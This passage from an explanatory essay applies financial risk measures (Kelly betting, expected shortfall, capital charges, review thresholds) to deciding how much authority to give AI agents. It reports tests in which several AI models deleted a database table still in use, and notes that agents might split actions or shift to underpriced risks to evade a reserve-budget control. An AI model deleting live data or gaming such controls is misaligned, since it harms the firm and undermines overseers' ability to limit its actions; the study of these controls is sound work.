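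Full Kelly can also lead to large losses when the odds are known exactly. Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an average gain of 14% on the amount staked, repeated 1,000 times from a starting sum of $1,000. The median final sum was $17,269 with full Kelly and $8,043 with half Kelly. But full Kelly failed to make a profit in 13% of the runs, compared with fewer than 5% for half Kelly, and its worst run ended with $18.

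Some investors stake much less than the Kelly rule allows. Ziemba describes a share purchase by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly fraction was 97.5% of capital, and Pabrai invested 10%. Ziemba thinks a stake far below the Kelly fraction was sensible, partly because the probabilities might have been wrong and Pabrai had other uses for the money.

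There is also a statistical argument for this caution. According to *Optimal Betting* (2025), fractional Kelly with perfect information is equivalent to full Kelly with shrinkage estimates, which pull a noisy measurement towards a more conservative value. Such a correction seems wise for an agent with a short clean record, since a few hundred periods without a failure cannot rule out a 0.5% risk per period. However, *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) accepts fractional Kelly as the usual remedy for short-term swings but treats the harm from estimation error as an open problem.

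Halving the stake helps much less if the firm has underestimated the size of the damage. Suppose it assumes that a failure destroys only the exposed amount, but the true damage is five times as large. The first failure then ruins the firm at 83% exposure and also at half that. Even a tenth of the original fraction, 8.3%, gives slightly negative growth. *Leverage and Uncertainty* (2016) extends the Kelly rule to heavy-tailed losses and finds that the recommended exposure depends on how likely and how large the extreme losses are, which no model can estimate accurately. Investors with different views of those losses will expect very different growth from the same exposure. A hard limit on the damage an agent can do is therefore probably more useful than a better estimate of how often it fails.

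### When capital falls too low to continue

In theory, a Kelly bettor who doesn't borrow can never go bankrupt, because some capital always remains after a loss. A firm with 83% of its capital exposed would keep 17% after a failure and need 72 good periods in a row to recover. Few firms would get the chance, because lenders might withdraw or customers might leave long before the money ran out.

*Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds such a threshold to the Kelly problem. In its model, a decision-maker chooses a fixed exposure at the start. If capital falls to the threshold, the process ends and the decision-maker receives a smaller residual amount. More exposure raises growth on the paths that avoid the threshold, but it also raises the chance of taking this loss and missing all later growth.

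In continuous time, where capital cannot jump past the threshold, the researchers prove that the best exposure is strictly below the Kelly fraction whenever capital could reach the threshold in the time available. Their main example is an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, for which the Kelly fraction is 10%. Over a very long period, the best exposure is 8.3% for someone who starts with 7.4 times the threshold, and 6.8% for someone who starts with 2.7 times. If the final loss is severe, the best exposure is lower still over intermediate periods. Lengthening the period at first makes capital more likely to hit the threshold, but eventually the growth outweighs the final loss, which can occur only once.

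The result can reverse when capital moves in discrete steps and the residual is only slightly below the threshold. Suppose capital is 105, the threshold is 100 and the residual is 90. With 22% exposed, one loss would take capital to about 82, but the decision-maker receives 90 instead. The best exposure near the threshold can then exceed the Kelly fraction, much as limited liability encourages risk-taking. This can happen only if a loss could take capital below the residual.

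A serious failure by an agent is a jump of this kind, so the exception could matter for a firm near insolvency. A healthy firm is in the first case because it has future business to lose. Zhang and colleagues assume that returns are independent and that the threshold is fixed and known. A real firm may not know when its lenders would withdraw support, but it can cut its exposure as its capital falls, an option the model leaves out.

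### Is long-run growth the right goal?

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to the Kelly rule for decades. Samuelson (2011), in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of a 1971 article, accepts that an investor who follows the rule is virtually certain to end up ahead over a long enough sequence, but denies that this makes it the best rule for everyone. A utility function states how much each level of wealth is worth to a person, and the Kelly rule maximises expected utility for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Samuelson argues that the rule is wrong for someone with different preferences, over any number of rounds.

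He illustrated the point in letters to Ziemba with three investors who can buy a share that is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its price. Dick has logarithmic utility and invests half his wealth. Harriet is more cautious and invests 22%, while Tom is bolder and invests everything. In the agent example with a 0.5% chance of failure, Harriet would expose 58% of her capital, Dick 83% and Tom 97%. Harriet knows that Dick will almost certainly end up richer than her, but she gives more weight to the unlikely cases in which he does very badly.

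Ziemba, who has used the rule in betting and trading, concedes that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. He replies that nobody claimed the rule was optimal for every preference, and that it has worked well in practice. Kelly had similarly conceded that if the game stops at a finite time, the best strategy depends on the gambler's preference between "being broke or possessing a fortune" (quoted in Cook and Flaherty, 2024, *Hedging in Sequential Experiments*).

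The Kelly strategy's long-run advantage may also come too late to matter. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the strategy can take a very long time to pull ahead in risky situations, including many business ventures. If a period in the agent example is a month, a 0.5% chance of failure means one failure every 17 years on average. More than half of firms would have no failure in their first decade, and among these, those that exposed everything would have grown fastest.

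Peters defends the growth rate on different grounds. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its average over all possible outcomes. In the coin toss, the growth rate of wealth is ergodic but wealth itself is not, because its average over outcomes grows while nearly every individual path shrinks. On this view, the logarithm describes what happens to capital when gains and losses multiply, whatever the decision-maker's psychology. If gains and losses add up instead, the same reasoning leads to maximising expected money. Two people who seem to differ in caution may therefore have the same goal in different circumstances.

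In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Adamou go further, writing that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility", since over time the growth-maximiser almost surely ends up with more. Samuelson had already granted that the growth-maximiser almost surely finishes ahead. He disputed whether a person should want that, and the mathematics of growth cannot settle the question.

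Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, reply that expected utility needs no assumption about ergodicity, because it only weighs outcomes that might happen. They also give a case where the growth rate ranks two options absurdly. A person has $10,000 and faces three rounds. The first option is certain to divide their wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving less than a cent. The second multiplies it by 10 each round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance per round of a loss so extreme that essentially nothing remains. The second option leads to $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, yet the first has the higher average growth rate. The case shows that a remote chance of near-total loss can outweigh a near-certain large gain under the Kelly rule, though a defender of Peters could call the test unfair because three rounds are hardly a long run.

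*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* provides some experimental evidence for Peters. People chose between gambles in two settings, with gains and losses adding up in the first and multiplying in the second. Their choices moved from roughly linear utility in the first to roughly logarithmic utility in the second, as Peters' theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version, note that the experimenters paid out on only ten of the 312 rounds in each setting and capped the total payout. They suggest that people may have been more cautious in the multiplicative setting because its odds were harder to work out.

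Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows that for a standard investment problem, maximising growth gives the same answer as expected utility with one particular degree of risk aversion. He also complains that ergodicity economics has little to offer on richer problems, such as an investor who earns a salary and spends money along the way. "Pseudoscience" seems too strong for a theory that has at least prompted an experiment. But his technical point holds, so a firm that wants long-run growth can use the Kelly rule without taking a side on ergodicity. For such a firm, exposure above the Kelly fraction adds risk and reduces growth, and any further caution is a reason to go below it.

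### Exposure that a firm cannot divide

The Kelly fraction assumes that a firm can expose any share of its capital. An agent with full administrator access can delete or leak everything the account controls, and the firm can't grant it 31% of that power. Splitting the work among ten agents that run on the same model doesn't help if one flaw could make them all fail together, because ten exposures of 8% would then amount to a single exposure of 80%.

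The firm can still compare the growth rate with and without the agent. If the agent adds 3% to the firm's total capital per period and a failure would destroy half of that capital, granting access increases growth as long as the chance of failure is below 4.1%. If a failure would destroy 90% of the capital, the limit is 1.3%, and at 99% it is 0.6%. If a failure would destroy everything, any chance of failure above zero is too high, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

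A failure would cost the firm with three settings for its agents $12 million, more than its $10 million of capital. The Kelly rule, like an infinite penalty for ruin, therefore rejects all three settings and cannot rank them.

The Kelly rule becomes useful again if the firm keeps its gains and can scale down its agents' work so that the gain and the possible loss shrink in proportion. For example, when agents run unattended, each unit of exposure earns 16% of capital a year and loses 120% in a failure.

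| Setting | Kelly fraction (share of the work) | Capital lost in a failure | Annual growth, full Kelly | Annual growth, half Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 82% | 99% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| Automatic screening | 79% | 95% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| Unattended running | 69% | 83% | 7.0% | 4.3% |

Screening is best at both full and half Kelly, although unattended running had the highest expected value. Full Kelly would be reckless for this firm, since a failure under full approval would leave it with $130,000. At half Kelly, a failure would cost the firm between 42% and 49% of its capital in all three settings.

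These growth rates also assume that the agents' gains grow in proportion to the firm's capital, but many do not. An agent that saves the accounts department 200 hours a year will not save 400 just because the firm has doubled its reserves. The firm in the original example pays out its gains, so they do not compound either. In such cases, even Peters' argument supports maximising expected money rather than expected log growth for as long as the firm survives, and the chance of ruin needs a separate calculation.

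## How should the worst losses be counted?

Expected value treats a 0.5% annual chance of losing $12 million as equal to a certain cost of $60,000 a year. The Kelly rule, at the other extreme, rules out any chance of losing everything. Banks and insurers often use measures between these two, based only on how much they could lose in the worst 5% or 1% of years.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

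Value at risk is the loss that a firm exceeds only with a stated small probability. If its 95% value at risk is $3 million, it loses more than $3 million in at most 5% of years. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss in a stated percentage of worst cases, such as the worst 5% of years.

For the firm with three settings for its agents, the annual chance of a $12 million failure ranges from 0.1% with full approval to 2% when they run unattended. All three chances are below 5%, so the 95% value at risk is zero in every setting, and it would still be zero if a failure cost $12 billion.

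Expected shortfall does distinguish between the settings. In 100 typical years of unattended running, the worst five would be two years with a failure and three years without any loss. Losses over those five years total $24 million, an average of $4.8 million a year. The same calculation gives $1.2 million for screening and $0.24 million for full approval.

Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn against the common shortcut of averaging only the losses larger than the value at risk. In the example, this shortcut gives $12 million for all three settings, because it leaves out the loss-free years, so the average doesn't reflect how likely a failure is.

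Expected shortfall is awkward to calculate from its definition, since one must find the value at risk first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that gives both at once. For a loss *L* and a confidence level β, such as 0.99,

expected shortfall = the minimum over *c* of { *c* + E[max(*L* − *c*, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

One can think of *c* as money that the firm sets aside at the start of the year, and of max(*L* − *c*, 0) as the loss that this money doesn't cover. In the formula at 99%, each dollar set aside costs $1, and each dollar of uncovered loss costs $100 multiplied by its probability. Setting aside one more dollar is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it is above 1%. The *c* that minimizes the total cost is therefore the value at risk, and the minimum total cost is the expected shortfall.

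With screening, a firm that sets nothing aside faces a cost of 100 × 0.5% × $12 million, or $6 million. Each dollar it set aside would save only 50 cents, so the value at risk is zero and the expected shortfall is $6 million. With unattended running, each dollar set aside saves $2, so the firm should set aside the full $12 million. That amount is both the value at risk and the expected shortfall.

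The formula also makes it easier to find which of many possible decisions has the lowest expected shortfall. When the losses come from a list of simulated scenarios, this search is often a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. A firm could in principle use the formula to set limits for dozens of agents together.

### Charging the firm for its capital

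Suppose the firm must hold capital equal to its 99% expected shortfall, and each dollar held costs it a fixed annual charge *r*. The charge is the gap between what the owners want to earn on their money and what it earns in reserve. The firm's annual result is then

*g* − *pL* − *r* × (expected shortfall).

| Setting | 95% expected shortfall | 99% expected shortfall | Result with no charge | Result with a 4% charge | Result with a 10% charge |
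|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | $0.24 million | $1.2 million | $0.988 million | $0.940 million | $0.868 million |
| Automatic screening | $1.2 million | $6 million | $1.340 million | $1.100 million | $0.740 million |
| Unattended running | $4.8 million | $12 million | $1.360 million | $0.880 million | $0.160 million |

Screening is best when the annual charge on capital is between about 0.33% and 7.3%. Below that range the firm should run its agents unattended, and above it, require approval for everything. The lower threshold is only about 0.33% because running unattended earns just $20,000 a year more than screening and needs another $6 million of capital.

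The charge in effect raises the cost of a failure. While the chance of failure is below 1%, the 99% expected shortfall is 100 times the expected loss. A 4% charge on the shortfall therefore adds four times the expected loss, so a failure counts as $60 million instead of $12 million. That is still less than the $100 million the firm gives up for each failure it avoids by moving from screening to full approval. The two amounts would be equal at a charge of 7.3%.

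With screening, the firm would hold $6 million in capital, and a $12 million failure would still ruin it. The $6 million is an average over years with failures and years without losses, and the firm never loses that amount in any one year. The figure works better as a price on risk than as a buffer against losses.

Expected shortfall also does not depend on how large a loss would make the firm fail. A 1% chance of losing $6 million and a 0.5% chance of losing $12 million have the same 99% expected shortfall, but a firm with $10 million of capital would survive only the smaller loss. Expected shortfall therefore complements the ruin probability but cannot replace it.

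### Coherence, and why bank regulators changed their measure

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. If one position always loses at least as much as another, its measured risk should be at least as high. Adding $1 million in cash should reduce the risk by $1 million, which lets people read the result as an amount of capital. Doubling a position should double its risk. The risk of two positions held together should be no greater than the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity.

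Expected shortfall has all four properties, but value at risk can violate subadditivity. Suppose two departments each run an agent with a 3% annual chance of losing $4 million, and the failures are independent. Each department's 95% value at risk is zero. But the chance of at least one failure is 5.9%, so the value at risk for the whole firm is $4 million. A firm that checked its departments one at a time would conclude it had no risk. The expected shortfall is $2.4 million for each department and $4.07 million for the firm, which is less than the two departments' total of $4.8 million.

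Subadditivity is harder to defend when keeping two things apart protects one of them. If two separate companies have $5 million of capital each and an agent loses $12 million at one, the other survives. If the companies had merged, the same loss would have destroyed both. A merger would help against a $7 million loss, which their joint capital would cover, so whether it reduces the danger depends on the size of the loss. Sandboxes rely on the same kind of separation. Expected shortfall can reflect that benefit only if the loss figures used to calculate it already do.

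Bank regulators abandoned value at risk for a more practical reason. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, had based capital requirements for trading losses on it, and added a version based on stressed markets after the financial crisis of 2007–09. But both versions "fundamentally ignored losses that had less than a 1% probability of occurring", according to the committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019). Banks had an incentive to hold positions that looked safe in normal conditions but could lose enormous sums in rare ones. A manager required to keep the 99% value at risk of a firm's agents at zero would have a similar incentive. Screening would meet the target as well as full approval does, and the manager would have no reason to limit the size of a failure.

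The Basel Committee's revised framework of 2016 replaced value at risk with expected shortfall for most trading risks. Under its *Internal models approach*, banks calculate expected shortfall daily at the 97.5% level. They must base it on the 12 months that would have been worst for their current holdings, in a record going back at least to 2007. If losses followed a normal distribution, 97.5% expected shortfall would be almost the same as 99% value at risk, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The change therefore matters mainly for positions whose losses have heavier tails.

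### The choice of cut-off

The theory doesn't determine whether a firm should look at its worst 5%, 1% or 0.1% of years. Rockafellar and Uryasev mention 90%, 95% and 99% as the usual levels, and the Basel Committee chose 97.5%. In the example, the choice of level can change which setting is best.

| Confidence level | Expected shortfall with approval | With screening | Unattended | Annual charges at which screening is best |
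|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $0.24 million | $1.2 million | $4.8 million | 0.56% to 37% |
| 97.5% | $0.48 million | $2.4 million | $9.6 million | 0.28% to 18% |
| 99% | $1.2 million | $6 million | $12 million | 0.33% to 7.3% |
| 99.5% | $2.4 million | $12 million | $12 million | None |
| 99.9% | $12 million | $12 million | $12 million | None |

A stricter level can be less cautious. At 99.9%, all three settings need the same capital, and unattended running is best whatever the charge. Once the chance of failure exceeds the cut-off, the worst share of outcomes consists entirely of failures, so making failure more likely doesn't change the expected shortfall. The 99% expected shortfall would be $12 million whether the annual chance of failure was 1% or 50%. At the 95% and 97.5% levels, every chance of failure in the example is below the cut-off, so expected shortfall is the expected loss multiplied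 by 20 and 40 respectively.

A firm that uses expected shortfall should therefore try several levels before relying on the result. Here screening is best at three of the five levels for any charge between 0.56% and 7.3%, which is some reassurance. If a sandbox instead capped each failure at $4 million, unattended running would earn $1.36 million after a 4% charge at the 99% level, before the cost of the sandbox, and would beat screening at every level in the table.

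### Losses that are too rare or too large

A bank can test a value-at-risk model by counting how often its losses exceed the forecast. Testing expected shortfall also requires knowing how large those losses were, and at the 97.5% level a bank has only about six of them in 250 trading days. A firm whose agents have a 0.5% annual chance of failure would wait 200 years, on average, to observe one failure. If the true chance could be anywhere from 0.25% to 1%, the firm's 99% expected shortfall could be anywhere from $3 million to $12 million, and the firm could not narrow that range from its own records.

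Banks have a similar problem with borrowers who default. The Basel Committee kept value at risk as the measure of default risk, at the 99.9% level over one year, and accepts that robust direct testing of such models "will not be possible". Banks must rely more on stress tests and on varying their assumptions, and must consider events worse than any in the historical record. For market risks that a bank cannot model, the committee requires a stress scenario. If the bank cannot produce one that its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss. The same default seems sensible for agents, and it gives firms a reason to build sandboxes and spending caps that keep the maximum loss small.

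Sarykalin and colleagues point out that value at risk is statistically more stable than expected shortfall, and can perform better on new data when the model of extreme losses is poor. Leaving out the part of the distribution that nobody can estimate well may then be an advantage, but a weak one for a firm worried about ruin, because that part contains the losses that could ruin it.

Heavy tails widen the gap between value at risk and expected shortfall. Of the two distributions compared earlier for the chance of ruin, the exponential one has a 99% value at risk of 4.6 average losses and an expected shortfall of 5.6. The heavy-tailed one has a value at risk of 9 and an expected shortfall of 19. If the tail is heavier still, the average loss can be infinite, and expected shortfall is then infinite at every level. This happens, for example, when the chance of exceeding a large loss only halves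 each time the loss doubles.

A firm that calculated expected shortfall from its past losses would still get a finite number, because any list of past losses has an average. That number would tend to keep rising as larger losses occurred. A firm can restore a finite value by counting losses only up to its own capital, but other people then bear any losses beyond that.

### Recalculating as events unfold

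An agent takes many actions in sequence, so a firm may want to recalculate the risk along the way. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) extended the theory of coherence to several periods, with new information arriving over time. Expected shortfall is not consistent over time, because a plan that looks safer than another today can look riskier at every later stage.

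Suppose a major outage has a 10% chance of happening in July, and the firm's agents would have to repair it. A quick repair has a 10% chance of causing a $12 million loss, and a slow repair has a 1% chance of causing a $13 million loss. Without an outage, the firm loses nothing. In January, the overall chance of a loss is therefore 1% with the quick repair and 0.1% with the slow one. The 99% expected shortfall is $12 million for the quick repair and $1.3 million for the slow one, so the firm plans to use the slow repair.

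If the outage happens, the firm recalculates. Each loss now fills the entire worst 1% of cases, so the figures are $12 million for the quick repair and $13 million for the slow one. The firm switches to the quick repair, which is ten times as likely to fail. Anyone could have predicted the switch in January, since the outage reveals nothing new about either repair.

A measure is time-consistent if such reversals cannot happen. If one option will look at least as risky as another in every situation that could arise later, it must also look at least as risky now. One way to achieve this is to work backwards, treating each later risk figure as a loss and measuring its risk. Doing this with expected shortfall gives $12 million for the quick repair and $13 million for the slow one in January as well. The firm no longer changes its mind, but from the start it prefers the repair that is more likely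 to fail.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, also works backwards but uses a different measure at each step, the entropic risk measure:

risk = (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γ*L*)],

where γ sets how cautious the measure is. With γ at 0.5 per million dollars, the quick repair scores $3.2 million in January and the slow repair $1.0 million. After an outage the scores are $7.4 million and $4.1 million, so the firm keeps to the slow repair.

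The entropic measure is not coherent, because doubling a loss more than doubles the risk. With the same γ, raising the cost of a failure under screening from $12 million to $24 million makes screening's score six times as high. A firm that can absorb some losses but not others may well want that. The bigger problem is that the measure, like Lundberg's bound on ruin, fails for heavy-tailed losses unless something caps them.

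### A reserve budget for each action

*Insuring Every Action*, the companion paper by the same author, turns this theory into the agent control mentioned earlier, a budget of reserve capital that has to cover each risky action. Software sorts each action into one of seven classes by its effects, without relying on the agent's description. Only four of the classes draw on the budget. If too little is left for an action, the software substitutes a safe default.

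| Class of action | Example | What happens if the budget is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Counting the rows in a table | It runs, at no charge |
| Adding data | Appending an entry to a log | It runs, at no charge |
| Small payment | Issuing a coupon below a fixed cap | It runs, at no charge |
| Changing data | Updating a customer's address | The software records the proposed change without making it |
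| Destroying data | Deleting a table | The software logs the proposal |
| Large payment | Issuing a refund above the cap | The software drafts it for a person to approve |
| Commitment to an outsider | Emailing a customer | The agent pauses and a person takes over |

The price of an action is the risk of carrying it out minus the risk of its safe default. The reserve is a deliberately high estimate of that price. Running an action reduces the budget by the full reserve, even if no loss follows, so an agent that does nothing wrong will still run out eventually.

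If the reserves are high enough, the total loss from the agent's actions stays within the total reserve with a stated probability, which was 95% in the tests. This value-at-risk guarantee doesn't limit the loss in the remaining 5% of cases. Those cases could include every one in which the firm in the example fails, since its chance of failure is well below 5% even when its agents run unattended. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. If an agent takes 100 priced actions and they share the 5% equally, each reserve may be too low only 0.05% of the time. Estimating such a reserve without assuming a particular distribution takes about 2,000 comparable past cases.

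An agent might try to avoid a charge by splitting a large action into small ones. Chen proves that this saves nothing if the price depends only on the running total, since the charges then add up to the same amount. The proof covers actions within one defined unit, such as one company's payments over a set period, so spreading the actions across several accounts could still avoid the charge.

Tests of the software showed why the rule matters. In an early version, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, but ten $50 coupons needed none. The revised version requires 1.5 units for each dollar of the running total above $50, and it checks a whole bundle of payments before making any of them. The early version also required 230 units instead of 1,000 for a command to delete a table when the command arrived through a general-purpose database tool.

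### How much capital the agents needed

The paper measured how much authority the software allowed at each budget. Authority here is the share of an agent's actions that the software let run, usually with more serious classes of action counting for more. The curve of authority against budget starts near zero and rises as the budget becomes large enough to cover actions that use more of it.

| Environment | Cases | Reserve for half the authority | For three quarters | For 90% |
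|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Online shop | 30 recorded runs | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline bookings | 30 recorded runs | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Database | 360 recorded runs | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

The curves often rise in steps. In the airline runs, estimated losses grew 14-fold between budgets of 500 and 750 units, because the larger budget allowed the agent to make bookings. In the database runs, three AI models worked on four tasks, and the software replayed each run at different budgets. At 6,250 units, it blocked every destructive action and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, destructive actions went ahead in 53% of runs and the average loss was $947, compared with about $1,075 without a limit.

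The jump occurs because deleting one table needs a reserve of about 6,400 units. For the most dangerous action, the budget therefore worked much like an on-or-off permission. A small increase in the budget removed nearly all the protection, and a firm that didn't know how much reserve a deletion needs could easily set the budget high enough to allow one.

The refund simulation is better evidence for budgets. A fixed limit on each action released 75% of the authority with an average loss of $287, while a budget of 700 units released 77% with a loss of $147. The simulation counted the cost of refusing legitimate requests, so the software could not do well by blocking everything.

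In live tests at a budget of 6,500 units, two OpenAI models in all five of their runs deleted a table that was still in use. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two runs and never proposed the deletion in the other three. A firm that replaced one model with another might therefore need a different budget for the same work.

These results depend heavily on the paper's assumed loss values. The 22-fold gap between refunds and databases partly reflects the relative values assigned to a deleted table and a mistaken refund, and a firm with good backups might value them quite differently. The database figure is also inconsistent, at 6,457 units for half the authority in the comparison of environments but above 8,000 in another passage. The paper leaves several sensitivity tests to future work, including different payment caps and different ways to price unclear requests.

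The environments were also small. The shop and airline tests replayed old recordings, so the agents could not react when the software blocked an action. In live use, a blocked agent may try something else. Chen does not claim that charging for risk leads to better outcomes overall. An agent might have no safer way to do the task, or might shift to actions whose risks the prices understate. Reading is free at any budget, so the scheme puts no price on an agent's access to confidential files.

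## When is it worth stopping an action for review?

A firm can also set limits one action at a time, by comparing the cost of checking an action with the harm the check would probably prevent. Suppose an agent proposes a command that would earn the firm $100 if it is harmless and cost $50,000 if it is harmful. The firm can let the command run or block it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The command is harmless | The command is harmful |
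|---|---|---|
| Let it run | Gain $100 | Lose $50,000 |
| Block it | No change | No change |

An asymmetric loss penalizes one kind of error more than the opposite kind. Here a false block, which stops a harmless action, costs $100, while a miss, which lets a harmful action through, costs $50,000. If the chance of harm is *p*, blocking is better when 50,000*p* exceeds 100(1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. The firm should therefore block even a command that is 99.7% likely to be harmless, because its 0.3% chance of harm is above that threshold.

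*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule and applies it to credit cards. In its example, a bank earns 2% of each legitimate payment it approves and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2.1%.

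Elkan also warns against measuring outcomes from different starting points. The table above measures all four outcomes from the firm's position before the decision. If a firm instead recorded a false block as a $100 loss and a harmless command that ran as zero, it would still block the right commands but would miscount what its agents earned.

### The review threshold

Most approval systems have a third option, which is to send the action to a reviewer. The reviewer may be a person or another piece of software. Suppose a review costs *r*, a harmful action costs *L*, and the reviewer stops a share *q* of harmful actions and no harmless ones. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the expected cost is *r* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. The review is worthwhile when

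*p* > *r* / (*qL*).

If a review costs $2 and a harmful action would cost $50,000, a reviewer who catches every harmful action is worth using when the chance of harm is above 1 in 25,000. That threshold rises to 1 in 22,250 if the reviewer catches 89% of harmful actions, and to 1 in 3,400 if the reviewer catches 13.6%. Automatic screening and human testers, respectively, achieved those two rates in the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier.

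If the risk is high enough, the firm should skip the review and block the action. The table gives both cut-offs for a command that is worth $100 if harmless.

| Reviewer | Let the command run | Send it for review | Block it outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | Below 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 25,000 to 98% | Above 98% |
| Catches 89% | Below 1 in 22,250 | 1 in 22,250 to 1 in 57 | Above 1 in 57 |
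| Catches 13.6% | Below 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 442 | Above 1 in 442 |

A weak reviewer narrows the range of commands worth reviewing from both ends. Reviewing low-risk commands is no longer worth the $2, and high-risk commands are too dangerous to entrust to someone who will probably miss the problem.

Weak review also makes prevention more valuable. If agents run a million such commands a year, 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and the firm can't tell which beforehand, the harmful commands cost it $5 million a year without review. Reviewing every command costs $2 million. A reviewer who catches 89% of the harmful ones leaves $550,000 of losses, for a total of $2.55 million. A reviewer who catches 13.6% leaves $4.32 million of losses, for a total of $6.32 million, so the firm would do better to review nothing. A sandbox that made the harm impossible would then be worth up to $5 million a year,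 compared with up to $2.55 million for a firm with the better reviewer.

Real reviewers also stop some harmless actions. If they block a share *f* of them, at a cost of *B* each, the threshold becomes (*r* + *fB*) / (*qL* + *fB*). With no false blocks, a software check that costs one cent and catches 89% of harmful commands has a threshold of 1 in 4.45 million, so it is worth running on nearly everything. If it also blocks 1% of harmless commands, at a cost of $100 each, the false blocks cost an average of $1 per harmless command, a hundred times the cost of the check, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 44,000.

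A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate fairly easily. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the catch rate is near 89%, about 150 planted errors would be enough to measure it to within five percentage points.

The chance of harm is much harder to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task, and suggests relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. But to be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below 1 in 22,250, a firm would need to see about 67,000 actions, none of them harmful. Relaxing the requirements gradually may still work better than a fixed rule. In simulations in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026), a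 policy that adjusted an AI system's authority as evidence arrived did best when the system's quality was fragile, improving or high. When quality stayed poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on an established process did better.

### Abstaining, deferring and erring on the safe side

The review threshold builds on work in pattern recognition, where a system that is unsure of its answer can decline to give one. Chow derived the best rule for declining in 1957 and developed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Franc, Prusa and Voracek state the rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), saying that the system should decline when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds a fixed cost of declining. If that cost is a $2 review by a reviewer who is never wrong, Chow's rule gives the top row of the table above.

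A firm may not know what a review costs, but it may know how many its staff can do. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had also solved this version of the problem in 1957. Franc and colleagues prove that a system should rank cases by expected loss and decline those above a cut-off, whether its designers fix the cost of declining, the acceptable error rate or the share of cases it must answer. If staff can review 200 actions a day, they should therefore take the 200 with the highest expected losses, assuming they judge all actions equally well.

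That assumption often fails, because an action that confuses the software may confuse the person too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) summarises research on "learning to defer", which trains a system both to decide cases and to recognise when an expert is more likely to be right. For a firm, this means using a different catch rate for each kind of action. If a reviewer catches 95% of wrong payments but only 5% of disguised commands, a $2 review is worthwhile for payments when the risk exceeds 1 in 23,750, but for commands only when it exceeds 1 in 1,250.

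Some decisions concern an amount, such as how much money to reserve against an agent's mistakes. For these, the economist Hal Varian proposed the LINEX loss in 1975, originally for assessing property values. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, gives it as

loss = *b*(exp(*a*Δ) − *a*Δ − 1),

where Δ is the estimate minus the true value, *b* sets the scale and *a* sets the asymmetry. If *a* is negative, the loss grows almost exponentially when the estimate is too low and almost linearly when it is too high. For example, take amounts in millions of dollars, with *a* = −2 and *b* = 1. An estimate that is $2 million too low scores 49.6, while one that is $2 million too high scores 3.0.

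The best estimate is then deliberately higher than the mean. If the true value follows a normal distribution with variance *v*, the best estimate is the mean minus *av*/2. With *a* = −2 and amounts in millions of dollars, a firm that expects to lose $4 million, with a standard deviation of $1 million, should plan for $5 million. Zellner used this result to argue that biased forecasts are not necessarily irrational. A security team that regularly predicts more damage than occurs may be weighing its errors sensibly.

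For other distributions, the best estimate is (−1/*a*) × ln E[exp(−*ay*)], where *y* is the true value. If *y* is a loss and *a* is negative, this is the entropic risk measure described earlier, with γ = −*a*. It fails for heavy-tailed losses in the same way.

### Tired reviewers and long queues

The catch rate and the cost of a review can both change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A similar decline in an approval queue would mean more false blocks.

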